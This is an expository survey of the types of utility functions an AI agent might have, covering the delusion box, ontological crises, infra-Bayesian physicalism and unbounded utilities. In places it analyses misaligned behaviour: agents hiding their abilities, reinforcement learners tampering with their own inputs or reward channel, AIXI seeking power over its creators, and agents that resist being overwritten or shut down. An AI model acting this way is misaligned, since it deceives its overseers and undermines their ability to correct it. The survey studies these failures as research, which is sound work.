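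These numbers are illustrative, but Xu and Hubinger describe the same incentive. What people type into a search engine depends on what it can do, so an agent that values its answers to the questions it actually gets has a reason to hide its abilities. It is choosing both a decide function and a distribution of inputs. Xu and Hubinger think the problem arises only if the agent believes it has logical control over other instances of itself, meaning that its decision also determines theirs. They add that such reasoning might also lead to deception.

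Fixing the weights in advance removes the incentive to fail hard questions on purpose in this example, since doing so would then score only 49.5%. But someone has to choose the weights, and Xu and Hubinger say it is unclear which ones would make the agent behave properly. Scoring the agent by its worst response needs no weights, but it lets one strange input determine the whole score.

### Is it irrational to break independence?

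The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms help show how much these richer types add. Subramani and colleagues consider environments with finitely many trajectories, and rankings of policies that depend only on the lotteries the policies produce. If no function on trajectories can express such a ranking, the ranking violates continuity or independence. The lexicographic ranking violates continuity. The operator who wants recycled wire at least half the time violates independence: she prefers recycled wire to new wire, but is indifferent when each option is replaced by a lottery with an even chance of that option or recycled wire. The preference for the robot that would stop doesn't violate either axiom. The argument doesn't apply to this preference because it depends on more than lotteries over trajectories.

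Subramani and colleagues ask whether these objectives are reasonable exceptions to the axioms or are unreasonable. They see little reason to go beyond functions on trajectories if preferences over lotteries ought to satisfy continuity and independence, at least for rankings that depend only on those lotteries.

The answer seems to depend on the preference. The designer who subtracts three times the variance from the mean gives a guaranteed total of 0 a score of 0. A 10% chance of 10, with 0 otherwise, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so she scores it 1 − 27 = −26. She would therefore turn down a chance of a higher total with no risk of a lower one, which is hard to defend if she wants higher totals, whether or not she accepts independence. The mother's preference for tossing a coin also violates independence, but it doesn't make her give up anything she wants.

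A common argument for independence is that people who violate it change their minds partway through a plan. When the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother again prefers a toss to handing over the treat. If she decides afresh each time by the same ranking, she'll never stop tossing. If she chooses the policy "toss once and accept the result" and keeps to it, she stops after one toss. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, since paying is part of the best policy but looks bad once the coin has landed. If an agent follows the policy it ranked highest, no series of trades can leave it worse off, by that ranking, than another policy would have. This protects the agent from exploitation by its own standards, but it doesn't make the ranking sensible, as the designer's case shows.

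Whether a preference violates independence also depends on the domain. If trajectories included the probabilities with which the robot chose its wire, a function on trajectories could give 1 whenever the recorded probability was at least ½. Policies themselves could instead be the outcomes. An agent that maximizes the expected value of J over lotteries between policies satisfies all four axioms, including independence.

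The mother's utility function assigns 1 to the policy "toss a coin for the treat" and 0 to each of the policies "give it to Abigail" and "give it to Benjamin". If someone else tosses a coin to decide which of the last two policies she follows, the expected value of that lottery is 0. The difference is odd unless she has some reason to care who tosses the coin, because each child has an even chance of the treat in both cases.

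## What the agent observes or what is there

Xu and Hubinger's structural agents value their own way of deciding. Most agents value the things their decisions affect, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts these into four types.

| The utility function takes | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | E → ℝ | A paperclip maximizer, which counts the clips in the universe |
| Observations | O → ℝ | An agent that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality |
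| Internal states | I → ℝ | "Meditation bot", which wants only inner peace |
| Actions | A → ℝ | "Twitch bot", which just wants to twitch |

Xu and Hubinger also give each function the time step as an input, so that an agent can care more about the near future. A utility function can combine types too. For example, a utilitarian who refuses to do certain things, whatever the result, values both environment states and actions.

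If every environment state produces a different observation, a utility function on states can be rewritten as one on observations, and vice versa. This is true for a chess program that sees the whole board, but not for the paperclip robot, because a photograph of paperclips can produce the same camera image as real ones.

### AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what its environment is, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts. A program n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which makes a 10-bit program count eight times as much as a 13-bit one. Programs that would have produced different percepts so far drop out. AIXI then follows the policy π with the highest value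 of

the sum, over all remaining programs q, of 2^(−length of q) · (total reward q would deliver from now on if AIXI followed π).

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) credits Ockham with the preference for simple programs and Epicurus with the rule of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence. No computer can carry out the full calculation, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the model's major drawback. But Hutter reports that an approximation learned to play TicTacToe, Pacman and Kuhn poker without being given the rules.

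AIXI's percepts are part of its history, and its utility function reads the latest reward from that history:

u(h) = the last reward in h, with the type u: H → [0, 1].

The programs AIXI considers have internal states, some of which might describe clips in a tray, but the formula uses only the rewards a program outputs. If one program contains a full tray and another a photograph of a full tray, and both output the same percepts, AIXI has no preference between them. Suppose the paperclip robot's reward is a tenth of the number of clips in the camera image. An AIXI that understood its situation would choose "picture", which earns the maximum reward of 1.

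According to the wiki page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users wanted to teach it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. Their paper extends AIXI to other utility functions on histories.

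### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied what happens when agents like AIXI can change their own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent and applies a function

d: O → O

to every observation. If the environment outputs o, the agent receives d(o). The agent programs the box as part of each action, and until it does so the box passes everything through unchanged. The robot's photograph corresponds to a d that turns every image into an image of ten clips.

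| Agent | What it gets utility from | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal has been reached | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Histories it considered improbable | Not consistently |

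For the reinforcement learner, let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r its average reward if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P · 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P) · 1, which assumes a reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so it has an even stronger incentive to cheat. If reaching the goal takes eight steps and faking the observations takes three, it uses the box once P exceeds 2³ ÷ 2⁸ = 1/32.

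The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The box's output rules out very few because the agent programmed it, and while the box is on, the agent learns nothing about the more complex world behind it. This agent's utility function also takes histories as input, so a domain of histories doesn't always create a motive for self-deception.

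Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They assume that each agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

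An agent that uses the box may still act on the outside world. The reinforcement learner, for example, only has to change the reward and can leave its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case where the only alternative program always earns 0, they argue that the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward forever as long as nothing interferes with its code.

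### Changing what the function takes

Daniel Dewey, also writing in 2011, argued that reinforcement learners would alter their environments to get rewards whether or not this served their designers' goals. His observation-utility maximizer has no reward signal. Its designers write a utility function U on complete histories, and after a history h the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

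the sum, over all complete histories h′ that begin with h and a, of U(h′) · P(h′ | h, a).

U can deduct points for covering the lens, but the robot might then point its camera at a poster of paperclips, for which U deducts nothing. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* argues that the agent would exploit any flaw in its instructions against self-deception, so those instructions would have to be perfect, and nothing in the form of U shows how to write them. Dewey showed that this form fits any agent, using the same kind of construction that Shah later applied to the twitching robot.

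The same post proposes a different domain. With Q for the set of programs that the world might be running on and Aᵐ for the sequences of m actions, its utility function has the type

U: Q × Aᵐ → ℝ.

A world-program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, including whatever is behind the photograph.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* reaches the world in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment,

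λ(h) = the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. Then, with q = λ(h), it computes

u(h) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states and u_q assigns utilities to what happens in the model. Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he evaluates their happiness from that belief and not from anything he currently sees.

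In one example, the environment has three variables, each true or false. The agent can see two of them, and its utility is 1 when its action matches the third. It can overwrite what its sensors show. The third variable always copies the previous value of one of the visible ones, so an agent with working sensors can match it every time. That visible variable follows a rule that fails at random on 1% of steps. The agent doesn't overwrite its sensors because it would then match the third variable less often. Its best guess would be right 99% of the time after one missing reading, and its accuracy would fall towards 50% if the readings stayed missing.

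Hibbard proves this last step for an agent that has learned the correct model, and argues informally that the agent would very probably learn it. He offers examples but no general theorem. The agent protects its sensors only because it needs them. If the environment were deterministic and the agent had an accurate model, further observations would add nothing to its utility, and it would have no reason to use or avoid a delusion box.

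The final function u still has the type H → [0, 1]. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that it must take the entire history as input, because the agent infers its model from all of it. Unlike in AIXI, the function uses the history as evidence about the world. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* also separates reward from perception. Its agent never perceives the reward directly and has to estimate it through experiments that may take considerable time or resources, as the robot would if it had to stop work and count the clips by hand.

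### Replacing a utility on worlds with a reward on histories

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* (2018) defines a reward function R: H → ℝ on histories and a utility function U: W → ℝ on worlds, where a world includes everything that happens and the agent's full history. A reward function is easy to turn into a utility function, because the utility of a world can be the sum of the rewards along the history it contains.

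To go the other way, choose any reference policy π′. Let V(h) be the expected utility after history h if the agent follows π′ from then on. The reward for the latest step is then the change in V:

R(h) = V(h) − V(h without its last action and observation).

The first step's reward is V itself.

To apply this to the "picture" plan, we can ignore the stop button and assume the run has three steps, each long enough to make one clip. Utility is the number of real clips in the tray at the end. The robot also assigns a 2% probability to the hypothesis that a colleague tops up the tray to ten clips whenever the lens is covered. The reference policy is to make a clip at every remaining step.

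| | Make a clip at each step | Cover the lens, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| V after step 1 | 3 | 0.98 · 2 + 0.02 · 10 = 2.16 |
| V after step 2 | 3 | 0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · 10 = 1.18 |
| V after step 3 | 3 | 0.98 · 0 + 0.02 · 10 = 0.2 |
| Rewards | 3, 0, 0 | 2.16, −0.98, −0.98 |
| Total reward | 3 | 0.2 |
| Clips in the final image | 3 | 10 |

The intermediate values cancel, so the total reward is the expected utility given the full history. The reference policy affects when the rewards arrive but not their total, because no actions remain at the end. Averaging these totals over all the histories a policy might produce gives the policy's expected utility. So a robot that maximizes this reward ranks policies exactly like one that maximizes real clips, and neither covers the lens.

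For endless runs, every bounded reward function with discounting has a matching bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions have no matching reward function of this kind. In Armstrong's counterexample, utility is 1 if the agent never takes a certain action and 0 if it ever does. Suppose the action is unplugging the stop button, and the reference policy is to unplug it. Then V is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to leave the button alone. No bounded reward can express this preference, because discounting shrinks any bounded penalty towards zero if the agent waits long enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty at step 100 would have to be about 38,000 to have the same effect as a penalty of 1 at the start.

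### What the robot expects before it covers the lens

The utility function in the table is the number of clips, regardless of what the robot believes, while the reward function depends on the robot's prior. If the robot gave the helpful colleague a probability of 40%, the reward for "picture" would total 4, and covering the lens would rank above making three clips. A robot with the utility function and the same prior would make the same mistake, and with the lens covered it would never see an image that corrected the mistake. The two functions rank actions the same way as long as the same prior is used with both. If designers calculate the rewards from their own beliefs and install them in a robot with different beliefs, the two rankings can differ.

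The equivalence also requires the robot to judge its plan by what it expects before acting. If "picture" erased the robot's memory of covering the lens, the robot would then see ten clips and might well believe they were real. A commenter under Armstrong's post worries that an agent would erase its memory for this reason. The reply is that this would tempt only an agent that wants to *believe* its utility is high. An agent that maximizes expected utility values the plan at the 0.2 clips it expects now, regardless of whether it will later believe there are ten.

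A reward on histories gives the same answer only if the history includes the act of covering the lens. The probability of a world given a full history doesn't depend on the robot's policy, because the history already lists the robot's actions, but the probability given only an image does. An image of ten clips means ten real clips if the robot works honestly and almost none if it follows "picture". Designers who set the reward for each image by watching honest robots would assign 10 to this image. That reward would be accurate for every robot they had watched, but it would make "picture" the best plan for the next robot.

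The expectation must also cover every hypothesis the agent takes seriously, whereas Hibbard's λ keeps only the most probable one. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the tray contains ten clips and a 60% chance that it is empty, and uses both hypotheses to predict test results. One test always reports "full" for a full tray, but it also reports "full" for an empty tray 60% of the time. The probability of a "full" report is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.76, and that report would raise the chance of ten clips to 0.4 ÷ 0.76, or about 53%. A robot that kept only the most probable hypothesis would then assume there were ten clips, so it would value running this test at 0.76 · 10 = 7.6. It would value a perfectly reliable test at only 0.4 · 10 = 4, so it would prefer the misleading test even though its utility function concerns the world. A robot that averaged over both hypotheses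 would value each test at 4.

Armstrong's proofs assume the agent calculates all these expectations exactly, so he claims the equivalence only for logically omniscient agents. For real systems, he suggests using a utility function when the designers know which final outcomes are ideal, and a reward function when they know which moves are good but not where those moves should lead.

### Finding the clips in the model

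A robot that values real paperclips and averages correctly over its beliefs gains nothing by fooling its own camera. Its designers still have to specify which part of the world counts as a paperclip, because the type U: Q × Aᵐ → ℝ accepts any computer program as a possible world, and a program doesn't necessarily include labels for the paperclips in it.

According to Hibbard, designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility function directly in terms of its states. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based utility function. For the physical world, which they know partly, he proposes that they supply specifications, such as descriptions, images or tables of numbers, for the agent to match against structures in the model it learns. In the example with three hidden variables, the specification is "the environment variable that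 is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. In other environments, several variables might fit, or none. To apply a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

A mistaken match can do harm without any self-deception. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard notes that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Specifications can also be too loose. If the paperclip robot's specification is a set of pictures of paperclips, the robot might fill the tray with soft wire that matches the pictures but can't hold paper together. It would do this with its camera uncovered and an accurate model of what was in the tray. A specification that fits at first may also stop fitting, because Hibbard expects agents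 to keep learning, and the structures the specification picks out can change as the model changes.

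## Utility when the agent's picture of the world changes

Hibbard's agents look for paperclips in a model that they keep revising. A revision can remove the states on which the designers defined the utility function, and the function is then undefined for everything in the new model.

Suppose an agent values diamonds, and its designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. A world-state in their model lists atoms, each with an element and a position, and

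u(s) = the number of carbon atoms in s with bonds to four other carbon atoms.

The agent then learns nuclear physics and adopts a model whose states list protons, neutrons and electrons, but don't label anything "carbon". The obvious new definition of a carbon atom is any atom whose nucleus has six protons, but other definitions also fit the old theory, which treated carbon atoms as permanent and identical. Carbon nuclei can actually have six, seven or eight neutrons (carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14), and carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen. The table gives the utility of three diamonds, each with 1,000 fully bonded atoms.

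| What counts as a carbon atom | Natural diamond | Pure carbon-13 | Pure carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six protons | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Six protons and a stable nucleus | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Six protons and six neutrons | 989 | 0 | 0 |

The three definitions differ by about 1% on the diamonds the agent already knew, but completely on diamonds it could only think of making after learning nuclear physics. The original utility function doesn't determine which definition to use.

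### Translating new states into old ones

This situation has been known as an ontological crisis since de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to resolve it. An ontology here is the model an agent uses to describe its environment. A utility function on observations would avoid the crisis, because a better theory doesn't change what the sensors can deliver, but de Blanc rejects that solution because designers care about what happens outside the agent. He keeps the original function and translates its inputs. If S₀ is the old set of states and S₁ the new one, the translation has the type

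φ: S₁ → S₀,

and the utility of a new state s is u(φ(s)). The translation may also be uncertain and return a probability for each old state, in which case the new state gets the average of their utilities.

De Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. The agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and that state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. Both models have the same actions and readings. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states, and to match the states exactly if the models differ only in those names.

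To find φ, he also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be a true inverse. Together they should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action on a new state, the agent can translate the state into the old model, apply the old rule for that action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The sensor readings should agree as well, and both tests should also work from old to new. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

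D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all x, of P(x) · log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)),

where P is the model's own prediction and Q the one obtained by translation. The divergence is 0 if the two are equal. He adds up the divergences for all states and actions and chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total.

His example is an agent in a corridor that can step left or right and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It believed that the corridor had four cells and discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them step by step, and settled on several different answers. The best result from ten runs was this:

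| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end translates to the right end, so the agent keeps its goal. Other goals would translate less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the new middle cell would be worth about half as much as the second cell, even though standing there wouldn't achieve any part of the goal. De Blanc points out that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers it, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

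A better search might settle on one map for the corridor, but sometimes two maps tie for best. Suppose the paperclip robot stands between two identical trays. Its only action is to turn round, its camera shows the same image either way, and its utility is 1 when it faces the left tray and 0 otherwise. The new model differs from the old one only in the names of its states. One map matches left with left and right with right, and another swaps them. Both have a total divergence of 0, but they give the robot opposite goals. The tie is unavoidable if φ may depend only on the models' structure, because swapping the trays leaves that structure unchanged.

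De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He meant it to start a discussion, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors, and time steps of different lengths.

### Values about things that may not exist

Designers who write a utility function by hand know what they meant by its inputs. An AI system that serves a person has to work with values that she holds in terms of her own model of the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, represents her as an ideal expected utility maximizer. Most of the variables in her model are latent, which means that she infers them instead of observing them. Trees, atoms and other people's feelings are all latent variables. Her utility function has the type

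u: values of her latent variables → ℝ.

The inputs to a person's utility function aren't her observations, since she wants other people to be happy and not just to look happy. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she can hope that he is living a good life even if she will never find out. The inputs aren't complete physical states either, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields.

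Some latent variables may correspond to nothing at all. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Believing that they are happy wouldn't satisfy her, but there are no ghosts. He calls it a "type error" to talk about satisfying such values outside the person's model. The pointers problem is to find which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and to say what "correspond" means.

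An AI system with a better model than hers may therefore make wrong predictions if it plans with her model, but her utility function may be undefined if it plans with its own.

De Blanc's φ always returns an answer, which can be a drawback. Suppose that in the person's model every house has a ghost that is permanently happy or permanently sad, with no visible difference, and that demolishing the house destroys the ghost. Her utility is 1 for a happy ghost and 0 otherwise. The AI system's model has only two states, "house standing" and "house demolished". The translation with the smallest divergence turns "house standing" into an even chance of a happy or a sad ghost, so a standing house is worth ½ and a demolished one 0. The system would therefore protect houses because of ghosts that aren't in its own model.

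Asking the person directly also has its limits. If the system shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, she may rank a world highly even if it contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. The system might then conclude that she only objects to genocides that reach the news. If it asks her to rank its possible actions instead, she has to predict their effects, and some actions may not fit into her model of the world, as genetic engineering would not fit into a premodern thinker's (Wentworth's example). She may also care about the happiness of people she will never affect, but the system can learn little about this from her everyday choices.

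The system could avoid the dilemma by adopting her prior as well as her utility function, then updating on its own evidence. If she would trust the system's physics after seeing that evidence, her prior updated on it would also assign that physics high probability. The resulting plans are good by her own standards, but people's actual beliefs are often a poor basis for planning, and someone would have to decide which of her beliefs she would endorse on reflection.

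Wentworth thinks some pointers work. Trees share a pattern, so examining one tree helps predict what others are like. An alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern, so "tree" probably refers to something that both its model and ours can represent.

### Demski's case against reductive utility

Wentworth keeps the utility function and asks what its inputs refer to. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether an agent needs a utility function on worlds at all. He calls the view he criticizes "reductive utility" and breaks it into three claims.

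1. Worlds are physical configurations. A list of basic facts, such as the positions and momenta of particles, settles everything (except perhaps where in the world the agent is), and the agent's beliefs are about which list is true.
2. Utility is a function of worlds. Once the physical facts are fixed, nothing about utility can remain uncertain. If an agent values beauty, its utility function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.
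3. The function is computable. A program can calculate the utility of any world to any desired precision.

The first claim leads to ontological crises, because a change in the basic physics changes the domain. Demski replies that an agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, rather than beginning with a list of particles, so its beliefs can be about either. He disputes the second claim by arguing that utilities can attach to events, which are propositions in Jeffrey's sense. The third claim excludes preferences that depend on a whole infinite future, such as wanting someone to press a certain button eventually, because a program can read only a finite part of a world before it returns a value.

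Demski treats the expected utilities of events as basic and requires only that they obey the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. So when the diamond agent learns nuclear physics, "this ring contains a diamond" can stay in the domain and keep its old value, and new propositions about neutrons divide it into more specific cases.

No real agent could keep all its expectations consistent, since that would mean noticing every logical consequence of its beliefs at once. Demski therefore prefers a version based on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, provided that no one can too easily exploit them with bets that are sure to cost it money. Utility is then a quantity that the agent keeps estimating, and the estimates need not come from an underlying function. This standard is permissive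 enough that an agent can meet it while putting off a task forever, always expecting to stop, which Demski grants could be a problem in a system that people build.

In a later comment, Demski conceded that he had set up a "false dichotomy" to make three separate points. A person can define utility on worlds without requiring it to be computable, or define it on events and still require it to be computable.

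### What the axioms leave out

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Demski's post and agreed that the problem of ontology is real. In her view, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She thinks Demski hopes to do this with logical induction but hasn't yet shown that it can be done.

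The diamond agent illustrates the gap. Let "there is a diamond here" have a desirability of 10. The agent learns that a diamond can be made of ordinary carbon or of pure carbon-13, and it gives the second case a probability of 1%. If the desirabilities of the two cases are x and y, the axioms require

0.99 · x + 0.01 · y = 10.

Setting both desirabilities to 10 satisfies this equation. So does setting them to about 10.1 for ordinary diamonds and 0 for carbon-13 diamonds, or to 20 and −980. The axioms therefore allow both an agent that doesn't care about neutrons and one that would go to great lengths to prevent carbon-13 diamonds. Keeping the old proposition in the domain preserves its value, but the agent still needs a rule for assigning values to the new propositions.

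Kosoy also argues that the agent doesn't have to give up its utility function. She and Alexander Appel had proposed a different domain in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). They first consider giving each physical theory a translation into one fixed set of states on which the designers have defined utility, much as de Blanc does. They object that this would make absurd laws about paperclips seem plausible to an agent that favours simple hypotheses. Once a theory includes a translation into paperclips, a law such as "if all the paperclips are red, electromagnetism becomes stronger" adds very little to the theory's length. Stated in terms of particles alone, the same law would be enormously complicated.

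### Utility on running programs

Kosoy and Appel instead define utility on facts about computations. Physical theories disagree about what the world consists of, but the same list of programs can serve for all of them. Let y be an assignment of an output to every program on the list. The agent doesn't know which assignment is correct, because it can't run every program. Let α be the set of assignments compatible with everything that happens in the physical universe. Kosoy and Appel use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. In terms of utility, their function has the type

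U: {(y, α) : y is a member of α} → ℝ.

A program counts as running if every assignment in α gives it the same output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every assignment in α gives 63, the universe performs the multiplication somewhere, such as in a calculator, someone's head, or a grid of seven rows of nine objects. If one assignment gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer.

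Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states and a joint belief about those states and the programs' outputs. The bridge transform turns this belief into one about which programs are running. Suppose a lamp has a 90% chance of being on if a certain program outputs 1 and a 20% chance if it outputs 0. The two distributions share a 20% chance of "on" and a 10% chance of "off". Within that shared 30%, the lamp behaves the same whatever the program outputs, so there is at most a 30% chance that the program isn't running.

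The method needs a weaker kind of belief than a single probability distribution. An ordinary Bayesian agent certain that 7 × 9 = 63 would have no other assignment to put in α, so the multiplication would count as running in every universe. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of decision under deep uncertainty, represents a belief as a set of distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set.

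To build an agent that values diamonds, the designers choose a theory in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical chemistry, and write a program that simulates it. A history that contains diamonds is real if the universe runs the corresponding simulation, in the sense that physical events depend on its results. The agent can then adopt nuclear physics, and later quantum field theory, without changing its utility function. It only has to work out whether the universe, as the new theory describes it, still runs the chemistry simulation.

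The designers' choice of theory still matters. Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right definition of diamond, and that definitions which agree in our universe may disagree in others. Carbon-14 decays, which can't happen in a chemistry where carbon is permanent, so whether a lump of it counts as diamond depends on how much the chosen theory leaves unspecified. They also leave open what to do if the theory involves chance.

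The same domain would work for a person and an AI system with different sensors, which makes it easier to say what it means for them to share a utility function. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values resemble the diamond case, with a "theory of people" in our brains in place of chemistry. Someone would still have to extract that theory, and the construction doesn't show how.

### The monotonicity principle

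The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the universe might always reveal small-scale events that depend on the program. An agent that plans for the worst case must therefore allow for any number of additional programs. This leads to the monotonicity principle, under which utility can't fall when the universe runs more programs.

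Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room. In the table below, which uses illustrative numbers, the agent likes the green room and finds the red one worse than having no experience. The last column gives each situation's value under the agent's worst-case reasoning, which is the lowest utility assigned to any situation in which the universe runs at least the same programs.

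| Experiences that occur | Utility assigned | Utility in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −4 |
| Green room only | 5 | −1 |
| Red room only | −4 | −4 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

The agent ends up indifferent between the red room and no experience, although the designers assigned the red room a value 4 lower. No choice of values would make the agent prefer no experience to the red room.

For any agent of this kind, the destruction of everything it cares about is the worst possible outcome, and adding another world unconnected to this one never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than its own death, and extra copies of it never do harm. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

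People find the principle hard to accept because they can easily imagine lives, or whole worlds, that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, in rough order of plausibility:

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, so the principle doesn't apply to them.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be sure that death is the end, so a preference for death may reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife.
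- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

They also argue that an AI system with a user's values, adjusted to obey the principle, would usually do almost as well as the user could want. It would fail if it had to choose between destroying everything and an even worse future, but by then something else would probably have gone badly wrong. They admit they may have overlooked other failures. A year later, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

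The 2025 post, whose mathematics is also by Kosoy, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. Roughly, the new "conservative" version keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the agent's beliefs allow. The agent can now conclude that a program isn't running, and it can prefer no experience to the red room.

The change has a drawback, which a footnote to the post illustrates with two possible assignments, 1 and 2, and one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about which assignment is correct, the conservative transform implies that α contains both, so physics doesn't depend on the difference. If the agent then learns that assignment 1 is correct, the transform implies that α contains only 1. Ruling out assignment 2 has therefore introduced a possibility that the transform had previously excluded.

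Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 but set it aside because they expected this defect to interfere with learning in some way. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* accepts the defect and identifies the missing theory of learning as the largest remaining gap. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with the new transform could reliably learn which programs its universe runs.

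## What values a utility function may take

Kosoy and Appel's utility function on running programs returns a real number, as do nearly all the others described so far. Real numbers have no upper limit, any two of them are either equal or one is larger, and enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. An agent's preferences can conflict with any of these properties, in which case the codomain must be restricted to a subset of the real numbers or contain something other than single numbers.

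### A gamble without a price

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the expected winnings as

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past any finite sum, though few people would pay much to play.

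In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of money, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has utility n, the St. Petersburg game has expected utility ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 3 + … = 2, the same as a certain $4. But the sum is infinite again if the prizes are $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, because their utilities are 2, 4, 8, …. According to *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), in 1934 Karl Menger concluded from such a game that utility functions must be bounded.

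Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values each extra dollar equally. To her, a version of the St. Petersburg game that pays nothing after n tosses is worth n dollars. The full game is better than every such version, so a ticket for it is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket always pays a finite sum, so Lin would rather keep anything she values above every finite sum, such as true love, than swap it for the ticket. So no outcome is exactly as good as the ticket. Adding infinite or other exotic values to the codomain doesn't help, because a sure outcome with the ticket's supposed value would still be either better or worse than the ticket.

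The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utilities if every lottery has finitely many outcomes. If the lotteries include the St Petersburg ticket, Lin's preferences violate continuity. She ranks $2 between nothing and the ticket, but even a one-in-a-million chance of the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so no mixture of the ticket and nothing is exactly as good as $2. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* considers dropping continuity but doubts that this resolves the paradox.

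Lin's preferences also violate what Russell and Isaacs call Countable Independence, the version of independence that applies to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. It implies that replacing every part of a mixture with something better improves the mixture. The ticket is a mixture of its prizes with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and also a mixture of copies of itself with the same weights. Since Lin prefers the ticket to each of its prizes, Countable Independence would require her to prefer the ticket to itself.

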